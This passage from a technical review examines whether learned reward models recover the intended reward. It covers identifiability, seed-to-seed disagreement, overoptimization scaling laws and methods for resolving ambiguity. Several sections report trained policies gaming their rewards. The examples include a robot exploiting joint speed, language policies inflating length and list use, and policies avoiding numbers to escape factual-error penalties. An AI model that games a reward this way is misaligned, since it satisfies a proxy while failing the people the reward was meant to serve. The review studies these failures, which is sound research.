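Underspecification is a plausible cause. If so, training on a fifth of the data left some weights badly wrong in ways that made little difference on the training pairs but that a policy could exploit, as Tien and colleagues' robot arm did with joint speed. More pairs from the same source fixed the problem, which they could not have done if the reward had been non-identifiable in the strict sense.

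The scale of the reward might also be responsible. "Edit. And" contains nothing toxic, so the true reward doesn't penalize it either. The penalty for drifting from the original model kept the expert coherent, and a reward with larger scores would weaken that penalty. The reported results don't separate the two explanations. They also don't show whether model size matters, because all of these runs used the same 1B model.

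### A problem with the calibration figures

The description of small models as "calibrated but uninformative" depends on how well their predicted probabilities match outcomes. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The score is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for always predicting one half.

On toxicity, the 1B model put 24.8 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. It gave the actual winner of each of those pairs a probability below one half, so the squared error was more than 0.25. Even if every other prediction was perfect, the Brier score must be at least 0.248 × 0.25 = 0.062, but the reported score is lower, at 0.0528.

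A calibrated model that is wrong on 24.8 per cent of pairs would have to do even worse, scoring at least about 0.124. It would reach that minimum only if it were certain and right on half the pairs and guessed on the rest.

All five pairwise Brier scores in the paper's tables are below the simple lower bound implied by the corresponding accuracy. For helpfulness with the 8B model, the reported score is 0.0500, but the bound is 0.068.

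The Brier scores and the accuracies therefore can't describe the same predictions. Platt scaling, a recalibration step that Bou and colleagues mention, may explain the mismatch. It fits a new logistic curve to the model's scores. If the expert's text always came first, a curve with a free offset could raise every probability towards 1 and lower the Brier score without changing any ranking. But then the Brier score would no longer measure the calibration of the Bradley–Terry model. Until the mismatch is explained, the claim that pairwise predictions are better calibrated than single-text ones has little support. The accuracies and AUROC figures don't depend on these probabilities.

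### What grew with the models

Bou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The reward is a linear function of frozen features, which may be too simple for complex behaviour, and weak features can "mask task structure and hinder identifiability". They also use a classifier in place of human judgement, and their language models are small or medium-sized. They suggest trying non-linear rewards, larger models, priors that favour a few important features, and actively collecting informative pairs.

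The first two suggestions would help with a capacity problem, but for ambiguity the last two are more promising.

Their comparison across sizes also changes several things at once. Each of the six main models had its own expert and its own pairs, so a larger model had a different test as well as different features. The models come from three families, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the family they are built on. Giving every language model the same texts and labels would most cleanly separate the effect of features from that of data.

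The results do support the conclusion that a linear function can detect toxicity more easily from the larger models' features. In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiment, the average scores of toxic and non-toxic sentences were about 1.9 standard deviations apart with the 70M model and 2.7 with the 410M model. Bou and colleagues report a similar increase, from 1.3 with Llama's 1B model to 1.8 with its 8B model. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change these measures, so the increases aren't an effect of arbitrary units.

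The improvement did not extend to helpfulness, where eight times as many parameters raised pairwise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Toxicity is often evident from the wording of a response, but helpfulness depends on what the user asked, and a reward computed from the response alone includes little information about that. A larger model may not add this information if the reward is still a linear function of the averaged states.

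## Do larger reward models recover the intended reward more reliably?

Joselowitz, Bou and their colleagues fitted linear rewards to frozen features of small language models. Developers who build reward models for real use usually train the whole network, which is often a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. Larger reward models tend to score higher on benchmarks, which measure how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, but a higher benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model has come closer to the reward people intended.

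### Why benchmark accuracy is weak evidence

Tien and colleagues' reward models ranked held-out pairs accurately but still led robots to learn the wrong behaviour, because the robots behaved during training in ways those pairs did not cover. Benchmarks for language models can miss the same failure, since they also test a fixed set of pairs.

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can even produce a worse policy. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026) used existing reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter (8B) language model to write programs. On RM-Bench, Skywork's general-purpose 8B reward model got 81.5 per cent of pairs right, while AceCodeRM-7B, a code specialist, got 72.2 per cent. Skywork's model also led on the benchmark's code questions. Yet the policy trained with it solved 29.3 per cent of problems, averaged over four test sets, against 33.2 per cent with AceCodeRM-7B.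 Some of this gap came from broken code that received high scores. Adding a syntax check and a fixed penalty for invalid code raised the Skywork average to about 32 per cent, still below the AceCodeRM-7B result.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar reversal among judges, which are reward models that read two responses and write a verdict instead of computing a score. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent after 250 steps to 82.3 per cent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

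A more direct test is to train several reward models of the same size on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. If the comparisons and the architecture together determine the reward, the models should agree on new responses. If they disagree in substance, at most one of them has learned the intended reward. Agreement would not prove that the models are right, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

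### Twenty-five reward models at each of three sizes

Eisenstein and colleagues ran this test by pretraining Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

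Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. The third used labels on individual summaries, marking whether each was consistent with its source. Average accuracy on held-out data rose with model size on all three tasks.

| Task | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 65.8% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Helpful dialogue | 66.7% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
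| Factual consistency | 86.7% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was never more than 1.2 percentage points, so a developer comparing them by accuracy would have considered them interchangeable.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had a policy write 16 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the one it scored highest (best-of-n selection with n = 16). This is a fair test of agreement because the pick does not depend on the scale of the scores or on the free constant for each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same response. Random picks would match about 6 per cent of the time.

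| Task and pair of reward models | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, different pretraining seeds | 44.7% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Summaries, same pretraining seed | 69.5% | 65.1% | 56.7% |
| Dialogue, different pretraining seeds | 40.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| Dialogue, same pretraining seed | 62.0% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size. As size increased, their agreement fell by about five points on summaries and rose by three on dialogue, so there was no clear trend. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, as one would expect if pretraining acts as a prior, but their agreement fell steadily with size on both tasks. Perhaps a larger network can fit the same comparisons in more ways, so the fine-tuning seed has more effect on the result, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

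Different picks would matter little if the top few responses were about equally good. We can check this by scoring each model's pick with other reward models. With 64 summaries to choose from, the 3B models scored their own picks 2.21 points above the average summary. Models with a different pretraining seed scored those picks only 1.68 points above average, or 76 per cent of the apparent gain. The share was 80 per cent for the 220M models and 74 per cent for the 770M models. On dialogue, with 32 replies to choose from, the shares were 78, 79 and 81 per cent from the smallest models to the largest. So roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent improvement existed only in the scores of the model that made the pick, and a 14-fold increase in parameters barely changed that.

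As Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write summaries, the reward models' rankings of its outputs diverged further, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak.

#### What averaging can and cannot fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. They used a larger T5 reward model to judge how often the summary each group scored highest out of 64 beat one from the original policy.

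| Reward used to choose | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

A single 3B model chose far better summaries than a single 220M model, but the benefit of averaging over pretraining seeds did not shrink as the models grew. On summaries, it was 3.6 points at the smallest size, 5.8 at the middle size and 4.7 at the largest. On dialogue, it rose from 2.5 to 3.7. If larger models were converging on one reward function, averaging them should have helped less. Five 770M models together also did about as well as one 3B model, with a similar total number of parameters.

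The T5 judge learned from the same comparisons as the models it assessed, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation of the 3B models with PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices. After reinforcement learning, however, it detected a decline in quality among the policies that had drifted furthest, a decline the T5 judge had largely missed.

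Averaging reward models cannot remove a mistake that they all make. In the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the training responses were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning with a 770M ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models in the ensemble produced the same result on their own. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, though preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Training for factual consistency led to short summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors.

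Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The comparisons provided little evidence for preferring lists, so the preference probably came from something the models shared, such as their architecture or pretraining corpus. Agreement between reward models can therefore overstate how clearly the data determine the reward.

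### How far a policy can push a reward model

In these experiments, larger reward models clearly reduced overoptimization, in which a policy keeps gaining on the learned reward while losing on the true one. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained dialogue policies with a drift penalty of 0.025 instead of 0.05, the larger judge's average score for policies trained on a single 220M reward model fell from 1.03 to −0.35. With a 770M reward model, it fell only from 1.83 to 1.51, and with a 3B one it rose from 2.02 to 2.32.

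The classic measurements of overoptimization are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6B reward model as the true, or "gold", reward, labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold reward closely followed

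R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of optimisation and the second is the damage. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak gain is then 1, at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. If β falls to 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400. A slightly better reward model can thus withstand much more selection.

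For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β changed. Policies optimized against larger reward models got better gold scores overall.

Larger reward models could not make up for missing data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and this threshold was not much lower for larger models. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons did. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold result conflicts with some of their internal findings.

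"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether the low loss comes from size or from data. This seems to contradict Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that equally accurate T5 models make different choices, but most points in the analysis are averages over several seeds, which hides the variation between seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues measured. The gold reward was also a network from the same family as the reward models trained to imitate it, so a larger reward model may match the gold reward more closely without coming closer to what people want.

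DPO and related methods show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' win rates. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Greater size could therefore reduce ambiguity in practice by making a model less likely to rely on the easiest feature that fits.

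#### The number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no equally clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, they prove that in a simplified setting

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt.

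The data part of the bound comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Responses that nobody compared look average, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that response exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3 per cent. Letting the policy drift much beyond K = log(pM) risks overoptimization and is unlikely to help.

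The bound holds for reward models of any size, but only because it makes the strong assumption that each response has its own independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models, however, generalise through shared features, and better features are the main potential advantage of a larger model.

The formula nevertheless fits real networks well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70B reward model, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection could reach. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation at each size, though for the smallest model the data could not distinguish it from a curve in log M. The number of prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, so the curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones. Model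 size could still matter, since a larger model could follow a higher curve of the same shape.

### Where newer reward models gain from size

Some recent reward models improve steadily with size. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models that reason in writing before they choose the better reply. For a conversation, the model first writes criteria for a good reply, and for a mathematics or coding problem, it first solves the problem itself. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 73.9 per cent with 7 billion parameters, 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion. Some older reward models that output only a score showed no such trend. InternLM2's 7B model, for instance, averaged 73.9 per cent and its 20B model 73.6.

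*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the RM-Bench results by domain. Between 7 and 14 billion parameters, RM-R1 improved on conversation, mathematics and code. Between 14 and 32 billion, its accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.2 per cent on mathematics and from 60.6 to 66.8 per cent on code, but fell slightly on conversation, from 75.6 to 75.3 per cent. A larger model can solve more of the mathematics and coding problems, and can then tell which answer is correct. The last doubling in size helped on questions where hardly anyone disputes what the reward should be, but not on conversation, where it is less settled what makes one reply better than another.

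The clearest benefit to a trained policy is also in code, where programs can be checked by running them instead of relying on another reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of programs in which one passed every test and the other failed at least one. Policies trained with these reward models solved 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 per cent of problems respectively.

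Data quality made a difference of similar size. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues replaced the carefully verified contest problems used to train the reward model with synthetic problems, whose automatically written tests are less reliable. The policy's scores fell by 0.7 to 4.4 points on three test sets.

Raychev and colleagues report the largest gains from size. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between short stories, then used each judge to train a policy. From a fit to 16 combinations of judge and policy, they estimated that doubling the judge's size improved the policy by 136 Elo points if the judge answered immediately and by 116 if it reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69 per cent of comparisons. Using a judge larger than the policy it trained could help, although among reasoning judges the 8B model did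 slightly better than the 14B one.

It is less certain what these ratings measure, because they came from a 32B reference model that learned from votes on Reddit and then supplied the labels for all the smaller judges. Every model in the experiment belonged to the Qwen3 family. A larger judge may have copied the reference better, including its quirks. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line, and few human readers would count such repetition as good writing. The fit also doesn't average over training seeds, so it doesn't show whether two 14B judges would agree with each other more than two small ones would.

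### Where smaller reward models match larger ones

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can follow a preference that the user states. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a set of prompts that each made one response the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for the short, formal response, while a request for an explanation for a teenagers' workshop called for the long, casual one. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

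| Measure | 8B model trained to output scores | 235B model prompted to rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice between two responses | 69.97% | 69.77% |
| Right choice among four responses | 49.16% | 49.27% |
| Same ranking for all three phrasings | 57.95% | 16.34% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was as accurate as the larger Qwen3-235B, a general language model not specially trained as a judge. But the larger model changed its ranking far more often when only the wording changed. An intended reward should not depend on such changes, so the 8B model was much more reliable by this measure.

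The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differed in training and in how they expressed their judgements. With the ranking method held constant, larger models did better. A prompted 7B model from an earlier Qwen generation chose correctly between two responses 58.2 per cent of the time and gave the same ranking for all phrasings only 1.6 per cent of the time. Zhou and Li conclude that limited capacity is not the only cause of the failures, and that the scoring method is fragile. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, so real users' preferences might produce a different order.

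Carefully chosen training data can also make up for size, at least on some questions. Anugraha and colleagues trained a 4B reward model on about 14,000 examples selected for variety and filtered for quality. It scored 80.6 per cent on RM-Bench, while RM-R1's 32B model, built on Qwen 2.5, scored 79.1 per cent. The lead came entirely from mathematics and code. The 4B model scored lower on conversation (67.9 against 75.3) and safety (86.9 against 93.9). It also started from a newer language model that was already strong in mathematics.

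In a fairer comparison, where both methods started from the same 7B model, R3 scored 75.2 per cent and RM-R1 scored 70.2. That five-point difference is nearly as large as RM-R1's gain from doubling its size from 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the R3 recipe held fixed, larger models still scored higher, with 80.6 per cent at 4 billion parameters, 81.4 at 8 billion and 84.0 at 14 billion.

Anugraha and colleagues also used seven reward models, with 4 to 49 billion parameters, to train the same 3B policy with DPO. The policy started at 15.7 on WildBench, a set of realistic user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Its score rose to 22.0 with their 4B reward model, 21.7 with their 8B model and 23.5 with their 14B model, which was trained on fewer examples. It reached 20.4 and 22.3 with RM-R1's 14B and 32B models, and 22.8 and 23.3 with two 49B models from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Training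 with the 4B reward model therefore produced a score 1.3 points below that of the better 49B model and 1.6 points above that of RM-R1's 14B model.

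## What information removes the ambiguity?

Well-chosen training data made some small reward models as useful as much larger ones, but which data help depends on what the existing comparisons leave undecided. Some methods collect new information about people's preferences, while others only add an assumption that selects one of the reward functions still consistent with the data, or measure how much uncertainty remains.

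| What is undecided | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The constant added to all scores for a prompt | Ratings of single responses against a standard shared by all prompts |
| The spacing of rewards, when choices contain no errors | Choices between gambles, or signs of how strong each preference is |
| Which of two correlated features people value | Comparisons that set the two features against each other |
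| Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment | Behaviour in sufficiently different environments |
| Whether a split vote reflects chance or distinct groups | Repeated questions to the same person, or choices among three or more answers |
| What people want, as opposed to how they choose | An assumption about how people choose |
| A preference that the model cannot represent | Better features |

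### Ratings against a fixed standard

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* works out how ratings can supply what comparisons lack. It uses a Gaussian reward model instead of Bradley–Terry. A response's value varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

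where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper's Proposition 1 identifies two changes that comparisons cannot detect. One adds the same number to every mean, and the other multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, both numbers can differ from prompt to prompt.

Proposition 2 shows that two thresholds, or anchors, remove this freedom. Raters say whether a single response meets a low standard τ₁ and whether it meets a higher standard τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ say yes, let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

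s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the standards are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". Half the raters call response A good and 84 per cent call it acceptable, so z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0, and both r and s are 1. Half also call response B good, but only 69 per cent call it acceptable, so z₁ is 0.5, s is 2, and r is still 1. The responses are equally good on average, but opinions about B vary twice as much, which we could not tell from the "good" ratings alone because they are the same for both responses.

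The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise level, so one threshold is enough. Comparisons already determine the differences between responses to a prompt, so an accurate rating of one response would determine the prompt's constant. But the raters must apply the same standard to every prompt. If they are stricter about medical advice than about jokes, the reward function will include that difference.

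The experiments took their anchor labels from an existing reward model and from language models acting as judges, not from people. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 71.7 per cent on RewardBench with Bradley–Terry, 73.2 with the Gaussian model alone, and 80.4 when anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash were added. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored slightly below Bradley–Terry (58.2 against 59.3 per cent).

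Removing the ambiguity cannot explain the gain on RewardBench. Neither of the two undetectable changes affects any predicted choice, so undoing them does not change pairwise accuracy. The gain probably came from the judge's opinions about quality, which the anchor labels also contain. The identification result matters more when developers compare scores across prompts.

### Rankings and other kinds of answer

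A rater who ranks four responses provides six pairwise comparisons. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the chance that a response comes first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The same rule then applies to the remaining responses. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same number, so rankings, like pairwise comparisons, can't determine the zero point of the scores, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* (2025). Rankings do provide more data per prompt and can reveal groups that pairwise votes hide.

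Raters could also say that two options are incomparable, for example because one car journey is faster and the other is safer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use such answers to learn a separate reward for each objective. They note that with several objectives, adding a constant is no longer the only undetectable change to the rewards.

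In their model with two objectives, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the two reward differences, and the chance of "incomparable" depends on the gap between those differences multiplied by a sensitivity γ. Suppose one journey beats another by 3.5 points on speed and loses by 0.5 on safety, with γ = 1. Differences of 2.5 and 0.5 with γ = 2 predict exactly the same answers, because the sum is still 3 and the gap has halved while γ has doubled. Yet these differences make the first journey better on both objectives. Allowing "incomparable" as an answer therefore introduces a new ambiguity if the learner also has to estimate γ.

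### Behaviour in several environments

Demonstrations in one environment leave many reward functions possible, but the same person's behaviour in other environments can rule some of them out. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose reward θ(s) for being in each state s is unknown. Each task adds a known reward R(s), and the person maximises the total.

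If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, the person either stays or leaves for a reference state where the total reward is 0. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.

Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the learner starts with a range of −1 to 1. With R(s) = 0 the person stays, so θ(s) is at least 0. With R(s) = −0.5 they leave, so θ(s) is at most 0.5. With R(s) = −0.25 they stay, so θ(s) is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, and ten narrow it to about 0.002. The learner can set R separately for each state and run this search in every state at once, so the number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of states.

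The known rewards work like a price and give θ a scale. Only a constant added to the reward of every state remains undetermined, and Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only change that never affects optimal behaviour in any task. (The constant is harmless here because runs never end, so nobody can collect more of it by delaying.)

This result assumes that the person always acts optimally and that rewards depend only on the state. The learner also needs to control which tasks the person is given. If someone else chooses the tasks, the person may be given the same one forever, and the demonstrations then reveal nothing new.

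Amin and colleagues show that a learner can limit its mistakes without identifying the reward. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward functions and acts on the one at the centre. When its policy is noticeably worse than the person's, the person demonstrates a better one, which rules out roughly half the ellipsoid. The learner then encloses what is left in a smaller ellipsoid. With ten unknown reward weights, each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4.4 per cent. For d unknown weights and a tolerated loss of ε, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes.

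#### How different the environments must be

Changing the dynamics can also help us infer how reward is divided among an action's possible results. The robot's reward is 1 + k for sliding left and 1 − k for sliding right, and we could not infer k from its behaviour on the original ice. On ice where it slides left 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 1 + 0.2k, so data that determine the expected reward also determine k.

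If the robot slides left 50.1 per cent of the time instead, the expected reward is 1 + 0.002k. An error of 0.01 in measuring that reward becomes an error of 5 in k, compared with 0.05 on the other ice. Two nearly identical environments can therefore identify the reward in theory but be of little use in practice.

### Combining sources with different blind spots

Skalse and colleagues prove that adding a second source of data reduces the ambiguity whenever the two sources are incomparable, meaning that each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other cannot (Theorem 4.1). The combined data distinguish every pair that either source distinguishes, so they leave strictly less ambiguity than either source alone.

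For example, three responses might have true rewards of −1, 1 and 2. One source of feedback gives error-free comparisons, and another labels each response good if its reward is positive and bad otherwise. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 fit the comparisons but not the labels, because the first response is labeled bad. The comparisons rule out rewards of −1, 2 and 1, which fit the labels, because the third response ranks above the second. Rewards of −1, 1 and 3 fit both sources, so some ambiguity remains.

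A second source does not always add information. With unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, adding a Boltzmann-rational person's demonstrations in the same environment would not rule out any more reward functions. The demonstrations might still help when comparisons are scarce. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and they suggest using data from several environments, as Amin and colleagues did and as Cao and colleagues did in 2021.

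### Choosing the most informative question

Active querying means choosing each new comparison based on what earlier answers left unresolved. A good comparison is one where the reward functions that still fit those answers predict different preferences.

Return to the training set in which every winning answer was both correct and long. Suppose two reward functions remain, equally probable, one giving 2 points for correctness and the other 2 points for length. The developer can ask one of three questions:

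| Question | Share choosing the first answer if people reward correctness | Share if people reward length | Difference | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct or short wrong? | 88% | 88% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| Short correct or long correct? | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 0.13 bits |
| Short correct or long wrong? | 88% | 12% | 76 points | 0.47 bits |

The last column is the expected fall in uncertainty about which reward function is true. It equals

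H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Settling the matter completely would take 1 bit.

The third question is the best at resolving the ambiguity. If a person picks the short correct answer, the probability that people reward correctness rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second such answer raises it to 98 per cent. The first question resembles all the existing data, so no number of answers to it would change the probabilities.

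A question with an unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. If two answers are equally correct and equally long, both reward functions predict an even split, so the vote doesn't help determine which function is true. A developer who only collects labels for pairs where one reward model's prediction is closest to even could waste many of them.

The method also depends on the learner's posterior capturing its uncertainty. The approximate posterior discussed earlier, which assumed independent weights, had very little uncertainty about the difference between the weights on correctness and length. A learner using that posterior would have little reason to ask the third question.

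#### A test in grid worlds

Chen and colleagues tried active querying in their grid worlds with misleading features. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of runs ranked from best to worst. It uses a Bayesian neural network to choose the run whose rank would be most informative, then asks for comparisons to place that run in the list. Placing a run among 64 others takes about six comparisons but shows how it compares with all 64.

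On the lava task, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC, 13.3 with single pairs chosen by expected information, and 8.7 with standard preference learning. On the simplest task, IMPEC reached 18.1, but choosing single pairs by expected information did worse than standard preference learning (7.3 against 12.9). None of the methods did well on a task about finding the right door.

With five seeds per method, the statistical evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues also kept the noise in the preferences fairly low. A wrong answer during sorting can put a run in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons, so the method may work less well with real raters.

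#### Training models to disagree

When reward functions are neural networks, nobody has a list of all the ones that fit. Training several networks with different seeds may not produce such a list, because they can all rely on the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, addresses this by training the models to differ.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could rely on either the animal or the background. They give one network several output heads and train all of them to label these pictures correctly. They also train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used, some of which show cows on sand.

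Training the heads to make independent predictions works better than rewarding them for disagreeing, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still uses the same feature. With independent predictions, one head can learn to rely on the animal and another on the background. A person then labels the few pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

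In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, this method with 4 new labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. The tests used classification tasks, not preferences, but the same rule for choosing what to label would select the third question in the table above. The method requires unlabelled examples in which the features don't match. If every available answer were either long and correct or short and wrong, there would be no examples on which the heads' predictions could differ.

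### Signs of how strong a preference is

Repeated votes on a pair reveal how strongly people prefer one response, but most preference datasets have only a few votes per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues look for this information in other records, such as how long a rater took to answer, since people often choose faster when one option is clearly better.

Some raters are slower than others overall, so ResponseRank compares response times only within groups, such as one rater's answers. If a rater picks A over B in one second and C over D in three, training favours a larger score gap between A and B than between C and D. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so nobody has to specify how to convert seconds into score differences.

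If a judge makes no errors, knowing how strongly they prefer one outcome to another can remove some ambiguity. The judge makes the same choices whether the worst, middle and best outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. But if the judge prefers the best to the middle more strongly than the middle to the worst, only the first set of values fits.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited votes already determine these gaps, so Kaufmann and colleagues state that ResponseRank has "the same identifiability properties" as Bradley–Terry. But ResponseRank needs less data. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the comparisons.

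The results with real preferences depended on the signal. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair. Using their level of agreement as the signal of preference strength raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry on that benchmark with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Annotation work may not fall by 30 per cent, since measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair.

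Real response times did not help. For a given rater, they were only weakly correlated with agreement (typically −0.08) but clearly correlated with the length of the texts (+0.47). Raters also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which may have hidden any effect of preference strength on their speed.

### Assumptions in place of information

A developer can also make the answer unique without collecting more human judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which fixes the constant for every prompt. But taken literally, this penalty assumes that the average pair of responses is equally good for every prompt.

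Suppose the true scores are 5 and 4 for two answers to an easy question, and 1 and 0 for two answers to a hard one. With the penalty, both pairs get scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These scores are fine for ranking answers to the same question or for giving several models a common zero point. But a developer who used them to select the best answers across questions would wrongly treat the answer worth 1 as equal to the answer worth 5.

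#### Larger margins on difficult pairs

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) claims "provable identifiability gains" for failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning. The method looks for failures, which are pairs that the learned reward function puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. Its max-margin version normally requires the preferred text to score higher than the other by a margin M, but requires a larger margin for failures.

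Their theorem shows that requiring a larger margin shrinks the set of acceptable reward functions, but this doesn't remove any ambiguity about which text is better. If a reward function meets the ordinary margin on every pair, multiplying it by a large enough number makes it meet the larger margin too, without changing how it ranks texts.

In the example of correctness and length, an ordinary margin of 1 requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, which weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy. Raising the margin to 2 excludes both, but (2, 0) and (0, 2) then qualify, so the data still don't show whether people value correctness or length. According to the paper's appendix, the margin is arbitrary and can be rescaled together with the weights.

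If the algorithm also limits the size of the weights, the larger margin can rule out some rankings, because the method then assumes that people have strong preferences about pairs that look close. People may be nearly indifferent about those pairs, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mistake indifference for an error.

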